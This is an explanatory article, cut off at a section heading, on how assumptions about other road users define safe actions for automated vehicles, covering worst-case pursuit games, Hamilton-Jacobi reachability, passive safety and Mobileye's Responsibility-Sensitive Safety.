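# Safe actions among other agents: how assumptions about other road users define what an automated vehicle may do

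## What makes an action safe when other agents also choose

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computer steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Many times a minute, the computer picks an action, such as a little more throttle or a turn of the wheel, which its designers want to be safe. Whether an action is safe depends on what happens next. Pulling out in front of a bus does no harm if the bus driver slows down and the car then gets up to speed, but it may end in a crash if either does something else. So any definition of a safe action must include assumptions about what the vehicle will do next and what other road users might do. Researchers and companies have made very different assumptions, especially about other road users.

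### States, actions and policies

The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose actions are in question. All other drivers, automated vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are the other agents. A state is everyone's position, speed and direction at one moment. An action is what one agent does with its controls during a short time step. Everyone acts at once, so the next state depends on the joint action, which is the list of all the agents' actions for that step. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it may meet. Collision states are the states in which the ego vehicle is touching something it should not touch. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) uses much the same vocabulary, taken from the theory of stochastic games, where the players' combined moves (and sometimes chance) determine the next position.

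The simplest useful case has one lane and two cars. Both travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with the ego vehicle behind. The state consists of the gap and the two speeds, an action is a choice of acceleration or braking, and a collision state is one in which the gap is zero. The ego vehicle has a response time of 0.5 s, the delay between a change on the road and its reaction. During that time it may still be accelerating at up to 2 m/s², because it had just decided to speed up. It then brakes at 6 m/s². The lead car brakes at up to 8 m/s². Each definition of a safe action sets a minimum gap, in metres, at which the ego vehicle is free to speed up, so we can compare definitions that otherwise have little in common.

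### From the next instant to a safe continuation

On the weakest definition, an action is safe if the next state is not a collision state. Suppose the lead car has broken down and is stationary 40 m in front of the ego vehicle. Driving on for half a second at 30 m/s covers only 15 m, so the action counts as safe, but the ego vehicle will still crash. Stopping from speed v at braking rate a takes a distance of v²/2a, which is 75 m at 30 m/s and 6 m/s². Roboticists call this situation an inevitable collision state, meaning that a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the vehicle follows. Thierry Fraichard and H. Asama introduced the term in 2004, in *Inevitable collision states*.

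A better definition requires the action to leave a safe continuation, meaning at least one way to keep driving without ever colliding. Isele and colleagues require that the action neither put the vehicle in danger at the next step nor force it into danger at a later one. Control engineers make a similar distinction between two sets of states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) defines the constraint set as all states that currently break no safety rule. The safe set is a smaller set within it, made up of states from which the controller, within its limits, can keep the system from ever breaking a rule. The largest safe set that any controller can achieve is called the viability kernel.

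The ego vehicle has fewer safe actions as it gets closer to the broken-down car. Suppose it holds one action for half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². It needs 95.3 m to stop if it first accelerates at 2 m/s², 90 m if it holds its speed, and 75 m if it brakes from the start. At a distance of 100 m, all three actions are safe. At 92 m, accelerating is no longer safe, at 80 m only braking immediately is safe, and at 70 m none of the three is safe.

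A computer can find this boundary without the formula. It starts with all states that are not collision states and removes those from which every action leads out of the set. It repeats this with the remaining states until no more are removed. With half-second steps and a speed of 30 m/s, the first pass removes all distances up to 14.25 m, which the car covers in one step even under full braking. The second pass removes distances up to 27 m. After ten passes the boundary reaches 75 m and stays there. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use a related probabilistic procedure for systems whose dynamics are not known in advance, and estimate each pass from recorded data.

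### A continuation that works against every assumed behaviour

A broken-down car makes no choices, but a moving one has a driver, and whether a continuation "never ends in a collision" then depends on what that driver does. Let Π_O stand for the assumed-behaviour set, the set of policies that a definition allows other agents to follow. With s for the state and a for an action, the safe action set is

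A_safe(s; Π_O) = {a : there is an ego policy starting with a such that, for every policy in Π_O, no collision follows}

The ego vehicle does not know which policy in Π_O the others are following, so a single ego policy must be safe against all of them, including the one most dangerous to the ego vehicle.

Recent papers on safety filters, programs that check a controller's proposed actions and step in when necessary, use the same pattern of "there is" and "for every". *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) defines its largest safe set as the states from which some control policy avoids failure under every admissible disturbance. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) defines safety one step at a time, so an action is safe if every state that could come next lies inside the safe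 set of states.

The one-step version and the policy version agree if Π_O limits what the other agents can do at each moment, for example by capping how hard they can brake, but they can disagree if Π_O consists of whole patterns of behaviour. Suppose Π_O contains only two drivers, one who always keeps left and one who always keeps right. After one move the ego vehicle knows which driver it has met, but a check based only on present positions does not use that information.

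A vehicle can use its safe action set in several ways. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes masking, which lets the learning system choose only among safe actions. It also describes two methods that correct an unsafe choice afterwards, one by replacing it with a safe action and the other by replacing it with the closest safe action.

After the ego vehicle takes a safe action, it can still follow a policy that made that action safe. As long as the other agents keep to Π_O, that policy's next action is safe too. A vehicle that starts with a safe action and keeps choosing safe ones will therefore always have another available. Engineers often keep such a policy ready as a fallback manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop, which the vehicle carries out if its planner finds nothing better.

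### Four choices behind every definition

The formula does not specify which ego continuations count, which policies others may follow, who reacts to whom, or over what time collisions matter. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows how much depends on such choices. It expresses six existing definitions of safety in a single mathematical framework, ranging from one that assumes a hostile opponent to one that assumes cars keep their speed and steering. The definitions differ in how the agents react, which controls each agent can use and, in some cases, the goal. The framework also lets the meaning of "unsafe" vary, so a head-on collision could count for more than a scrape, whereas the formula above treats all collisions alike.

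A designer might count as ego continuations every manoeuvre the vehicle can physically perform, or only a few that are easy to check. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, counts only braking. The check can then end when the vehicle has come to rest, but it guarantees only that the ego vehicle will be stationary if a collision happens, and another road user may still drive into it.

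A planner can assume that other agents follow a single policy, that they may do anything physically possible, or something in between. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) studies agents that plan as though everyone else followed a known default policy. This reduces computation because the planner need not consider how the agents might interact, but according to the paper, the results can be terrible when the assumption is wrong. Considering all interactions takes a lot of computation. With three agents and three actions each, there are 27 joint actions per step and about 200 trillion possible sequences over ten steps.

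Sometimes the assumption about other agents is never written down. In *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007), Fraichard discussed robots such as Rhino and Minerva, which guided visitors around museums. Their collision-avoidance software treated a walking person as a stationary object, so it could not guarantee safety among moving people. But the robots had worked in crowds without noticeable trouble. Fraichard's conjecture, which he called provocative, was that the people had avoided the robots. The same robots might have hit someone if the visitors had been blind. If he is right, the robots were safe only relative to a Π_O in which pedestrians look where they are going.

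Who can react to whom depends on what each agent knows about the others' actions. The ego vehicle's policy may or may not be able to depend on what the others have just done, and their policies may or may not depend on what the ego vehicle does. Some engineers model this problem as a differential game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the opponent in such a game sees the ego vehicle's control input at each instant and can adapt to it immediately, but cannot respond to future inputs.

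A planner with a short time horizon can miss a collision. If the ego vehicle is 70 m from the broken-down car and immediately brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the car after 3.7 s. A planner that checks only 3 s ahead finds no collision and accepts the action. A 5 s horizon would have been enough, because the ego vehicle needs 5 s to stop and a stationary obstacle will not come any closer after that. With moving obstacles, the collision can come arbitrarily late, so Fraichard argued in 2007 that a robot should in general reason over an infinite horizon, which few planners can do.

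### Why a wider assumption leaves fewer safe actions

If the other three choices stay fixed, enlarging Π_O can only shrink the safe action set. The proof is short. Let Π_O′ be a larger set that contains every policy in Π_O, and let a be an action that is safe for Π_O′. Then there is an ego policy that starts with a and avoids collision against every policy in Π_O′. Every policy in Π_O is among those, so the same ego policy avoids collision against all of Π_O, and a is safe for Π_O as well. Hence

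A_safe(s; Π_O′) ⊆ A_safe(s; Π_O) whenever Π_O ⊆ Π_O′

The two sets may turn out equal, if the added policies are ones that the ego vehicle could handle anyway.

In the car-following example, the assumption about the lead car can greatly change the required gap. If the lead car is certain to hold its 30 m/s, the ego vehicle needs a gap of a third of a metre, because it gains 25 cm on the lead car while accelerating and another 8 cm while braking back to 30 m/s. If the lead car might stop instantly, the ego vehicle needs its whole stopping distance of 95.3 m. Any assumption that includes a lead car holding its speed and allows nothing worse than an instant stop gives a gap between these two figures.

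Designers who find a definition too cautious therefore tend to look for policies they can remove. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) proposes estimating, during the drive, how much of the car's full steering and acceleration a human driver is likely to use, which gives a smaller set of unsafe states. In a highway merge example, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues reduce the steering and acceleration limits of the car already in the lane, because the merging car is responsible for yielding, and this substantially changes the unsafe region. Approximation has the opposite effect to removing policies. Computers usually enclose the possible next states in a simpler and somewhat larger shape, and Walter and colleagues note that this makes the computed safe action set smaller than the true one, just as if the others could do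 more than they can.

A wide Π_O may restrict a vehicle only slightly in ordinary driving. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) describes a filter that anticipates the worst action the other agents could take. According to the paper, a well-built filter of this kind should affect the controller mainly near unsafe states. That expectation is less reassuring in traffic that keeps vehicles near unsafe states most of the time.

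The proof does not rank two assumptions when neither contains the other, for instance when one permits hard braking but no lane changes and the other permits lane changes but only gentle braking. A longer list of safe actions also does not mean a safer vehicle, because the guarantee holds only for behaviour inside Π_O, and a real driver's behaviour can more easily fall outside a smaller Π_O.

### Left or right: why the order of the quantifiers matters

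Two agents meet in a passage with room for one on each side. Each goes left or right, as seen from the ego vehicle. They collide if they choose the same side.

| | Other goes left | Other goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Ego goes left | collision | no collision |
| Ego goes right | no collision | collision |

If the ego vehicle sees the other agent's move first, it can always respond safely by taking the free side. If it must commit beforehand, it has no safe plan, because each side is unsafe against one of the other agent's moves. So every move by the other agent has a safe response, but no single move is safe against all of them. It is easy to infer wrongly from the existence of a safe response to each move that one move is safe against all, and logicians list this inference as a fallacy.

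An ego policy can include reactions to the other agent, so the definition of the safe action set is less demanding than its opening words, "there is an ego policy", suggest. For example, the policy "wait, then take the free side" works against both of the other agent's moves if the ego vehicle can see the move in time. One step before the passage, stopping to look is therefore a safe action, provided the other agent commits first, but driving straight in is not.

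A narrower assumption about other agents can make an action safe, just as better sight can. If Π_O contains only agents who go left, the ego vehicle can commit to the right without looking. Rules about which side of the road to drive on have this effect as long as people follow them.

In practice, planners are unnecessarily cautious when they ignore the automated car's ability to respond to what a human driver does. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of keeping an automated car away from a human-driven one in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*. The first computes the human's forward reachable set, which contains every state the human's car could reach by a given time, and plans a path that stays out of it. This method ignores the automated car's ability to respond, and after a few seconds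 the set may leave hardly any road to plan on. The second works backwards from collisions and marks a state as unsafe only if some behaviour of the human would cause a collision whatever the automated car did in response. Many more states count as safe under this method because it allows for responses such as swerving when the human swerves.

A similar mistake is to check several obstacles one at a time. Fraichard imagines a robot in a trash compactor, with one plate closing in on it and another following slightly to one side. From some positions, the robot could escape either plate if it were the only one, but it cannot escape both. On the road, the ego vehicle may have to brake for the car in front and keep its speed for the truck behind. Separate checks would find a safe continuation for each vehicle but miss that no single continuation avoids both. Π_O therefore has to describe what all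 the other agents may do together.

### When no action is safe

An empty safe action set means that, whatever the ego vehicle does now and later, some behaviour in Π_O leads to a collision. The collision may still not happen, for example if the ego vehicle is far too close to the lead car but the lead driver never brakes. *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) calls such states temporarily safe, meaning that no violation has occurred yet but one will in the worst case. The vehicle has lost its guarantee of safety, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no fixed policy can restore it with certainty from outside the largest safe set.

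A vehicle that always picks safe actions does not run out of them while the other agents keep to Π_O. If its set of safe actions is empty, the vehicle may have started from a bad position, its brakes may be weaker than its designers assumed, or another agent may have done something outside Π_O, such as cutting in from the next lane when the assumption allowed for only a single lane. The definition does not rank unsafe actions. At 70 m from the broken-down car, braking at once leads to an impact at under 8 m/s and holding speed leads to one at 30 m/s, but neither action is in the set. The vehicle needs a further rule for choosing between them, and braking as hard as possible is the obvious candidate.

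The set can also be empty because Π_O is too wide. Fraichard considers obstacles that may move in any way they physically can. The region each one might occupy grows until it covers the whole workspace, so every path the robot could plan eventually runs into it. Every state then counts as an inevitable collision state, even that of a car parked in a square with one pedestrian at the far end. His restriction to braking continuations avoids this because the check ends when the vehicle stops, before the region has grown that far.

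## Other agents treated as hostile: the worst-case pursuit game

The most cautious definition includes in Π_O everything that other agents can physically do, given the limits of their engines, brakes and steering. An action then counts as safe only if it is safe against a driver who is trying to cause a crash. Few drivers are, but a plan that is safe against such a driver is also safe against one who is drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and the designer need not predict which. The ego vehicle's problem becomes a pursuit game, in which one player tries to catch the other.

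### A game on six squares

A six-square board shows how to solve such a game by hand. The players move between squares that share an edge.

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | wall | E | F |

A and B form a dead-end alley, and the other four squares form a loop. In each round, the ego vehicle moves one square or stays put. The other agent sees this, then also moves one square or stays put. They collide if they are on the same square, which leaves 30 collision-free pairs of positions.

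The method repeatedly removes unsafe positions, as in the broken-down car example, but with an opponent added. Each pass removes every position in which, whatever the ego vehicle does, the other agent has a reply that leads to a collision or to a position already removed. The first pass removes only the position with the ego vehicle in A and the other agent in B. If the ego vehicle stays, the other agent can move into A, and if the ego vehicle moves, it drives into B. The second pass removes two more positions, including the one with the ego vehicle in B and the other agent in C. If the ego vehicle retreats to A, the other agent can follow to B, which leads to the position removed in the first pass.

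| Pass | Removed with ego in A, other agent in | Removed with ego in B, other agent in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | D, E | D, E |
| 4 | F | none |

A fifth pass removes nothing, so the calculation ends with 22 positions. In every lost position, the ego vehicle is in the alley. When the other agent is in F, the ego vehicle can still get out through C in time from B, but not from A, which is one square too far away.

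The remaining positions are the winning region, from which the ego vehicle can avoid a collision forever. For each of these positions, the maximally permissive policy lists every ego move that keeps the game inside the region however the other agent replies. When the ego vehicle is in C and the other agent is in A, the ego vehicle may stay, go to D or go to E, which are three of its four possible moves. If the other agent is in D instead, the ego vehicle may only go to E. If the other agent is diagonally opposite in F, the ego vehicle must stay in C, because D and E are both next to F. The move from C into B is never on the list, so an ego vehicle that follows this policy never enters the dead end, even when the other agent is as far away as the board allows.

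According to *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), such a policy interferes as little as possible, because it rules out an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a classical result that a game of this kind has only one maximally permissive policy, that the policy depends only on the present position, and that computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. Dividing the permitted moves by the available ones measures how much freedom a policy leaves, and gives three quarters and one quarter for the first two positions above. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this measure and warns against maximising it, since a policy may permit many useless actions and exclude the few good ones.

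Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, applied the idea to automated vehicles among pedestrians and to drones. One program first computes every choice that is safe against all policies of the opponent, and a second then picks from these the choices with the highest expected reward. The vehicle may be unsure about some things, such as its exact position on the map, but it must observe everything that affects safety, so the method does not cover a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van.

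### The same game with continuous motion

Positions and speeds on a road vary continuously, so nobody can list them all. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the list with a value function V, which assigns a number to every joint state of the two vehicles. Write z for the joint state, u_E for the ego vehicle's control and u_O for the other agent's. In the form that Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues use, V solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

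∂V/∂t + min{0, max_{u_E} min_{u_O} ∇V · f(z, u_E, u_O)} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z)

The function ℓ(z) is the distance between the two vehicles, which is negative if they overlap. The function f gives the rate at which each part of the state changes under the two controls. The gradient ∇V gives the slope of V with respect to each part of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the vehicles move. The ego vehicle picks its control to maximize that rate, and the other agent picks its own to minimize it.

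Time runs backwards in this equation, from 0 to −T, where T is how far ahead the calculation extends. The "min{0, …}" prevents V from rising as the calculation extends further ahead, so V(z, t) is the closest that the two vehicles come within |t| seconds when both play as well as they can. Without it, V would be the distance at the end of that period, and two cars that had driven through each other would count as safe. The unsafe set consists of all states with V below zero.

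V also determines which controls to allow. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer and colleagues, 2022) defines the safety-preserving controls as those that keep V from falling whatever the other agent does. When the vehicles are far apart, this is stricter than the safe action set. An action that lowers V from 50 m to 45 m is not safety-preserving, but it leaves many safe ways to continue. The two sets are the same at the edge of the unsafe set, where V is zero and any fall loses the guarantee.

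In the car-following example, the joint state is the gap d and the two speeds, v_E for the ego vehicle and v_O for the lead car. Suppose for now that the ego vehicle has no response delay. The worst the lead car can do is brake at 8 m/s² until it stops, and the best reply is to brake at 6 m/s². The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. In the second case

V = d + v_O²/16 − v_E²/12

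At 30 m/s, the lead car needs 56.25 m to stop and the ego vehicle needs 75 m, so V = d − 18.75. The required gap in the game is therefore 18.75 m.

We can check the equation at this point, where both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the rate ∇V · f is −5u_E + 3.75u_O. Full braking by the lead car (u_O = −8) lowers V by 30 m per second, and full braking by the ego vehicle (u_E = −6) raises it by the same amount, so V stays constant. If the ego vehicle holds its speed while the lead car brakes fully, V falls by 30 m every second, and if it accelerates at 2 m/s², V falls by 40 m every second. Half a second of delay therefore lowers V by 15 to 20 m, a loss that the safe-distance formula in the next section includes.

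The gap also depends on speed, growing with its square. At 15 m/s the gap required in the game is less than 5 m, a quarter of the earlier figure. The textbook page *The region of inevitable collision* describes the same quadratic growth for a vehicle facing fixed obstacles.

Even this hostile definition rests on assumptions about what the lead car can do. If the lead car can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap is 30 m, and a vehicle following at 18.75 m is not guaranteed to be safe. The calculation also assumes that the lead car cannot reverse. If it could stop and then back into the ego vehicle, no gap would guarantee safety unless the ego vehicle could keep reversing indefinitely.

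In the equation, the min is inside the max, so the other agent moves second and can respond to each u_E. Moving second is often an advantage. It was in the narrow passage with a free side on the left or right, because each move committed the agent for a whole step. In car following, the order makes no difference, because u_E and u_O appear in separate terms and neither player's best choice depends on the other's. The same holds for any two cars that steer and brake independently, provided they can revise their choices at every instant.

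A rule that links the two players' controls can reverse which player has the advantage, because whoever moves second must choose a control that satisfies the rule given the first player's choice. Leung, Veer and colleagues learn such a rule from recorded driving and use it to exclude unreasonable behaviour. They let the other driver move first, because otherwise the definition would rely on that driver to behave responsibly, and they prove that this order gives the more cautious result.

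### Checking whether both cars could reach the same place

A simpler test ignores the pursuit game and accepts the situation if the two vehicles' forward reachable sets never overlap. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing the max in the equation with a second min, which treats the ego vehicle as though it were also trying to crash.

In the car-following example, suppose the ego vehicle may accelerate at 2 m/s² throughout. After 3 s it could have travelled 99 m, and the lead car, braking at full strength, only 54 m. The sets stay apart only if the initial gap is more than 45 m. After 5 s the ego vehicle could have travelled 175 m and the lead car would have stopped after 56.25 m, so the test requires a gap of about 119 m. That is more than the 95.3 m that the ego vehicle needs if the lead car stops instantly, because the test does not account for the ego vehicle's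 ability to brake.

| Ego vehicle | Lead car | Gap needed at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| avoids a crash (max) | avoids a crash (max) | anything above zero |
| avoids a crash (max) | seeks a crash (min) | 18.75 m |
| seeks a crash (min) | seeks a crash (min) | 45 m over 3 s, about 119 m over 5 s |

Once both cars have had time to stop, looking further ahead does not change the game's result, but the gap required by the overlap test grows with every extra second and reaches 344 m at ten seconds. The overlap test is still useful over short periods, because two vehicles that cannot reach the same place need no further analysis. A planner designed to drive close to other cars needs the game, and the planner for interactive driving in *DualShield* (2026) uses it.

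### The boxed-in car

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. Its example is a car in the middle lane of a highway, surrounded by other cars. Any of them could swerve or brake into it, and it can neither prevent this nor get away, so no action it takes is absolutely safe.

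Any highway with more than two lanes will put the car in this position sooner or later, so avoiding it, as they put it, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They conclude that drivers must make reasonable assumptions about each other, which is the starting point of Mobileye's definition.

Even in a single lane, adding a second car behind the ego vehicle can make a collision unavoidable. If Π_O contains a lead driver who brakes to a stop and a following driver who never brakes, the ego vehicle must eventually stop, however long the two gaps are, and the follower then hits it. Adding this hostile follower raises the required gap from 18.75 m to infinity.

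*Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) lists several special conditions, drawn from earlier work, under which absolute safety is possible. A robot moving in a plane among objects that can move arbitrarily can always avoid them if its top speed is a sufficient multiple of theirs. If the objects move in straight lines at constant speed, like asteroids, the robot can avoid them as long as they first appear beyond a certain distance, which depends on their number, size and speed. Neither condition holds on public roads, where cars are about equally fast and change speed and direction.

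### Being at rest when the crash comes

Bouraine and colleagues model an object with a known top speed and unknown intentions as a disc whose radius grows at that speed. Every state then becomes an inevitable collision state, as in the square with one pedestrian, so roboticists have weakened the goal.

They therefore guarantee only passive safety, which means that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. Fraichard's braking check gives the same guarantee. For this purpose, they define a braking inevitable collision state as one in which every braking trajectory hits something before the robot has stopped.

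To find these states, the program takes one braking trajectory at a time and marks every state from which some object would hit the robot along the way. A state counts as a braking inevitable collision state only if the program has marked it for every trajectory. Suppose a robot can brake either straight ahead or while turning left, but a lorry blocks the first path and a cyclist blocks the second. Neither object alone makes a collision inevitable, but together they do. The program can save time by trying only some of the braking trajectories, since leaving some out can only add to the states it treats as dangerous.

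Robots also cannot see everything around them, so Bouraine and colleagues treat every point on the edge of the visible area as an object that might start moving at top speed. They prove that the program can ignore anything beyond that edge, because it would have to cross the edge first.

The navigation program starts with the robot at rest, which is always passively safe, and accepts a control only if a braking trajectory remains available afterwards. The robot therefore stays passively safe at every step. If every moving object in an area followed the same rule, there would be no collisions, because at least one object must be moving for a collision to occur.

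The rule suits a slow robot in a building much better than a car on a motorway. Suppose the growing-disc model is applied to an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s among vehicles that can also reach 30 m/s. An oncoming vehicle could cover 150 m while the ego vehicle brakes over 75 m, so the road ahead would have to be clear of moving vehicles for 225 m. A vehicle less than 75 m behind could catch up with the ego vehicle before it stopped. The boxed-in car has far less space than this, so it is not passively safe either.

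A car can also drive badly and still satisfy passive safety. It might creep out of a driveway and stop across a lane, 40 m in front of a vehicle doing 30 m/s. The other driver needs 75 m to stop at 6 m/s², so the vehicles will collide, but the car that pulled out will already be at rest. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, discuss this weakness and a stricter goal, passive friendly safety, under which the robot must also leave others enough room to avoid it. They also introduce passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for part of its surroundings, for instance the front and sides, so that whoever runs into it from behind is to blame.

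Mitsch and colleagues verified control rules for each of these goals with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Their proofs cover sensor errors and imperfect brakes and hold for any values of the speed and braking limits, but they do not show that the assumed limits hold in real traffic. Both stricter goals also again require assumptions about other people, who must either use the room they are given or not come too close from behind.

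### Rival definitions in one equation

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation can express these assumptions too. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues use it to express their six definitions, as the table shows. Two of these definitions, NVIDIA's Safety Force Field and Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), have their own sections below.

| Definition | Ego vehicle | Other agent | Controls allowed |
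|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | avoids a crash | seeks a crash | everything physically possible |
| Forward reachable sets | seeks a crash | seeks a crash | everything physically possible |
| Safety Force Field | seeks a crash | seeks a crash | only procedures that bring a vehicle to a stop |
| RSS | no choice | no choice | one fixed deceleration each |
| Contingency safety | avoids a crash and comes to a stop | depends on the version | depends on the version |
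| Constant motion | no choice | no choice | present speed and steering |

The RSS entry leaves out the response time, which, according to the paper, could be added by letting the allowed controls change over time. Contingency safety needs a slightly different equation because the ego vehicle has a state to reach (a standstill) as well as states to avoid.

In this table, assuming a milder opponent does not always give a smaller unsafe set. Leung, Veer and colleagues compared several definitions for two cars over two seconds, on a grid of possible positions, directions and speeds. Under the worst-case game, 10.92% of the grid points were unsafe. The figure was 11.92% when both cars were assumed to brake as hard as possible without steering, and 12.22% when both were assumed to keep their velocity. Under these two definitions the other driver cannot attack, but the ego vehicle cannot swerve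 either. The results are consistent with the rule that enlarging Π_O can only shrink the safe action set, because that rule applies only when the ego vehicle's own options stay the same.

The worst-case game marked far more of the space to the side as unsafe than the learned definition did, including space occupied by cars that were simply travelling alongside in the next lane. Yet fewer than one in twenty of the situations examined in recorded highway traffic had a negative worst-case value, because even a hostile driver can do only a limited amount in two seconds.

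The merging example of Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues shows how a designer can use the equation to assign responsibility. They reduce the limits of the car already in the lane and lower the merging car's top speed, but leave the merging car its full range of controls. The resulting unsafe set makes the merging car responsible for leaving enough space when it cuts in front of a faster car.

In a second example, the limits depend on speed. At top speed a car has only a fifth of its normal steering range, and at its lowest speed only a fifth of its normal acceleration. This again changes the unsafe set noticeably. The paper sets these limits by hand and suggests that future versions could learn them from driving data.

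The equation helps engineers see where two definitions differ, but cannot decide which limits are right, as Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues say themselves.

Changing an assumption can also enlarge the unsafe set. *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning* (2026) changes the cyclist's part of the game to reflect how cyclists react to cars. This adds states to the unsafe set in which the car is about 2 m from the cyclist and moving much more slowly, which in theory should be harmless.

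### More than one opponent

Solving the equation on a grid soon becomes impossible as agents are added. Describing two cars takes five numbers: two for their relative position, one for their relative direction and one for each car's speed. With 50 values for each number, the grid has about 310 million points. A third car adds four numbers, which brings the grid to about two quadrillion points.

Many programs therefore consider agents one pair at a time, but this can fail when there are three. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) computed the safe set for two air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air, assuming that both try to avoid each other. This took under an hour on one graphics processor, and the method worked with two aircraft. They then added a third, placed so that every pair was inside its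 safe set. The aircraft came closer than the minimum distance, even though all three tried to avoid a collision. Engineers call such a region a leaky corner, where each pair could avoid a collision on its own but no manoeuvre works for all of them.

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues use the hostile game to calculate a safe range. Beyond this range, an aircraft could stay safe from another even if the other were hostile, but any closer it may need the other's cooperation. With a minimum separation of 2,200 ft, the range came to 4,600 ft. If at most one other aircraft is within range, the two can coordinate and the rest can keep away. They prove this rule only from the viewpoint of one aircraft, and the other aircraft's manoeuvres may still interfere with each other. To deal with that interference, they rely on a learned policy trained to avoid crowding.

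Pairwise games can also make a vehicle too cautious. *Safe and Human-Like Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2022) describes planners that play a separate game against each road user and adopt the most conservative result. If every vehicle does this, they may all end up waiting for each other.

Another approach is to replace the grid with a neural network. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and times. The computation required then depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, and much less on the number of state variables. Later versions include the game against an opponent. In *RA-PI-DeepONet*, Kokolakis, Varghese and colleagues (2026) train a network that takes the region to avoid as an input, so a new obstacle does not require a new solution.

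However, a network only approximates V, and a small error where V is near zero can make an unsafe state appear safe. According to *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), neural safety filters carry no guarantee by themselves, though a later check can certify them with high probability. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, find the problem worse when one network must cover many obstacle arrangements, because it may fail unnoticed on the rare ones. They design their network so that its remaining errors are on the cautious side. In tests that included a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state, their method collided much less often than the alternatives they tested.

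Grid methods also make errors. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tests a neural method on a game between an automated car and a hostile human driver. A standard grid program produced false patterns where the value function changed sharply. The network's boundary between safe and unsafe matched the outcomes of simulated games between the two cars better than the grid program's did.

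Some of the largest groups appear in work that does not assume a hostile opponent. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains three simulated robots to avoid each other, then uses their policies without further training in groups of up to twenty. Groups of up to eight had no collisions. In random layouts, the share of runs with a collision stayed below 1% for up to sixteen robots and reached 3.3% for twenty. Each robot took 0.6 milliseconds to choose an action, regardless of group size. But all the robots had learned to avoid each other, so the results provide little evidence of how they would perform against a driver who had not learned to do so.

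## Other agents assumed to behave reasonably: Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS replaces the goal of having no accidents, which the boxed-in car cannot meet, with the goal of causing none. The ego vehicle must also be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. If a neighbour swerves into the boxed-in car, the two cars still collide, but the boxed-in car has broken no rule.

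To decide who causes an accident, RSS draws on tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Tort law includes a duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms and court rulings. Drivers assume the worst about each other within reasonable limits. For example, they allow for the car in front braking hard, but not for it stopping instantly. RSS expresses such limits as numbers. Π_O then contains every policy within the limits, however awkward for the ego vehicle, and no others.

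Mobileye wanted a definition of safety that engineers can check by proof, because test driving would take too long. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that an automated vehicle has a thousand times fewer would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The definition also had to be sound, meaning that it agrees with how people understand the duty of care, and useful, meaning that it does not make the car so cautious that it blocks traffic. A rule that allowed lane changes only when they disturbed no one else, for example, would be too cautious to be useful.

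RSS starts from five common-sense rules:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Leave others enough room when you cut in.
3. Never take the right of way, but wait until others give it.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

### A safe distance from the car in front

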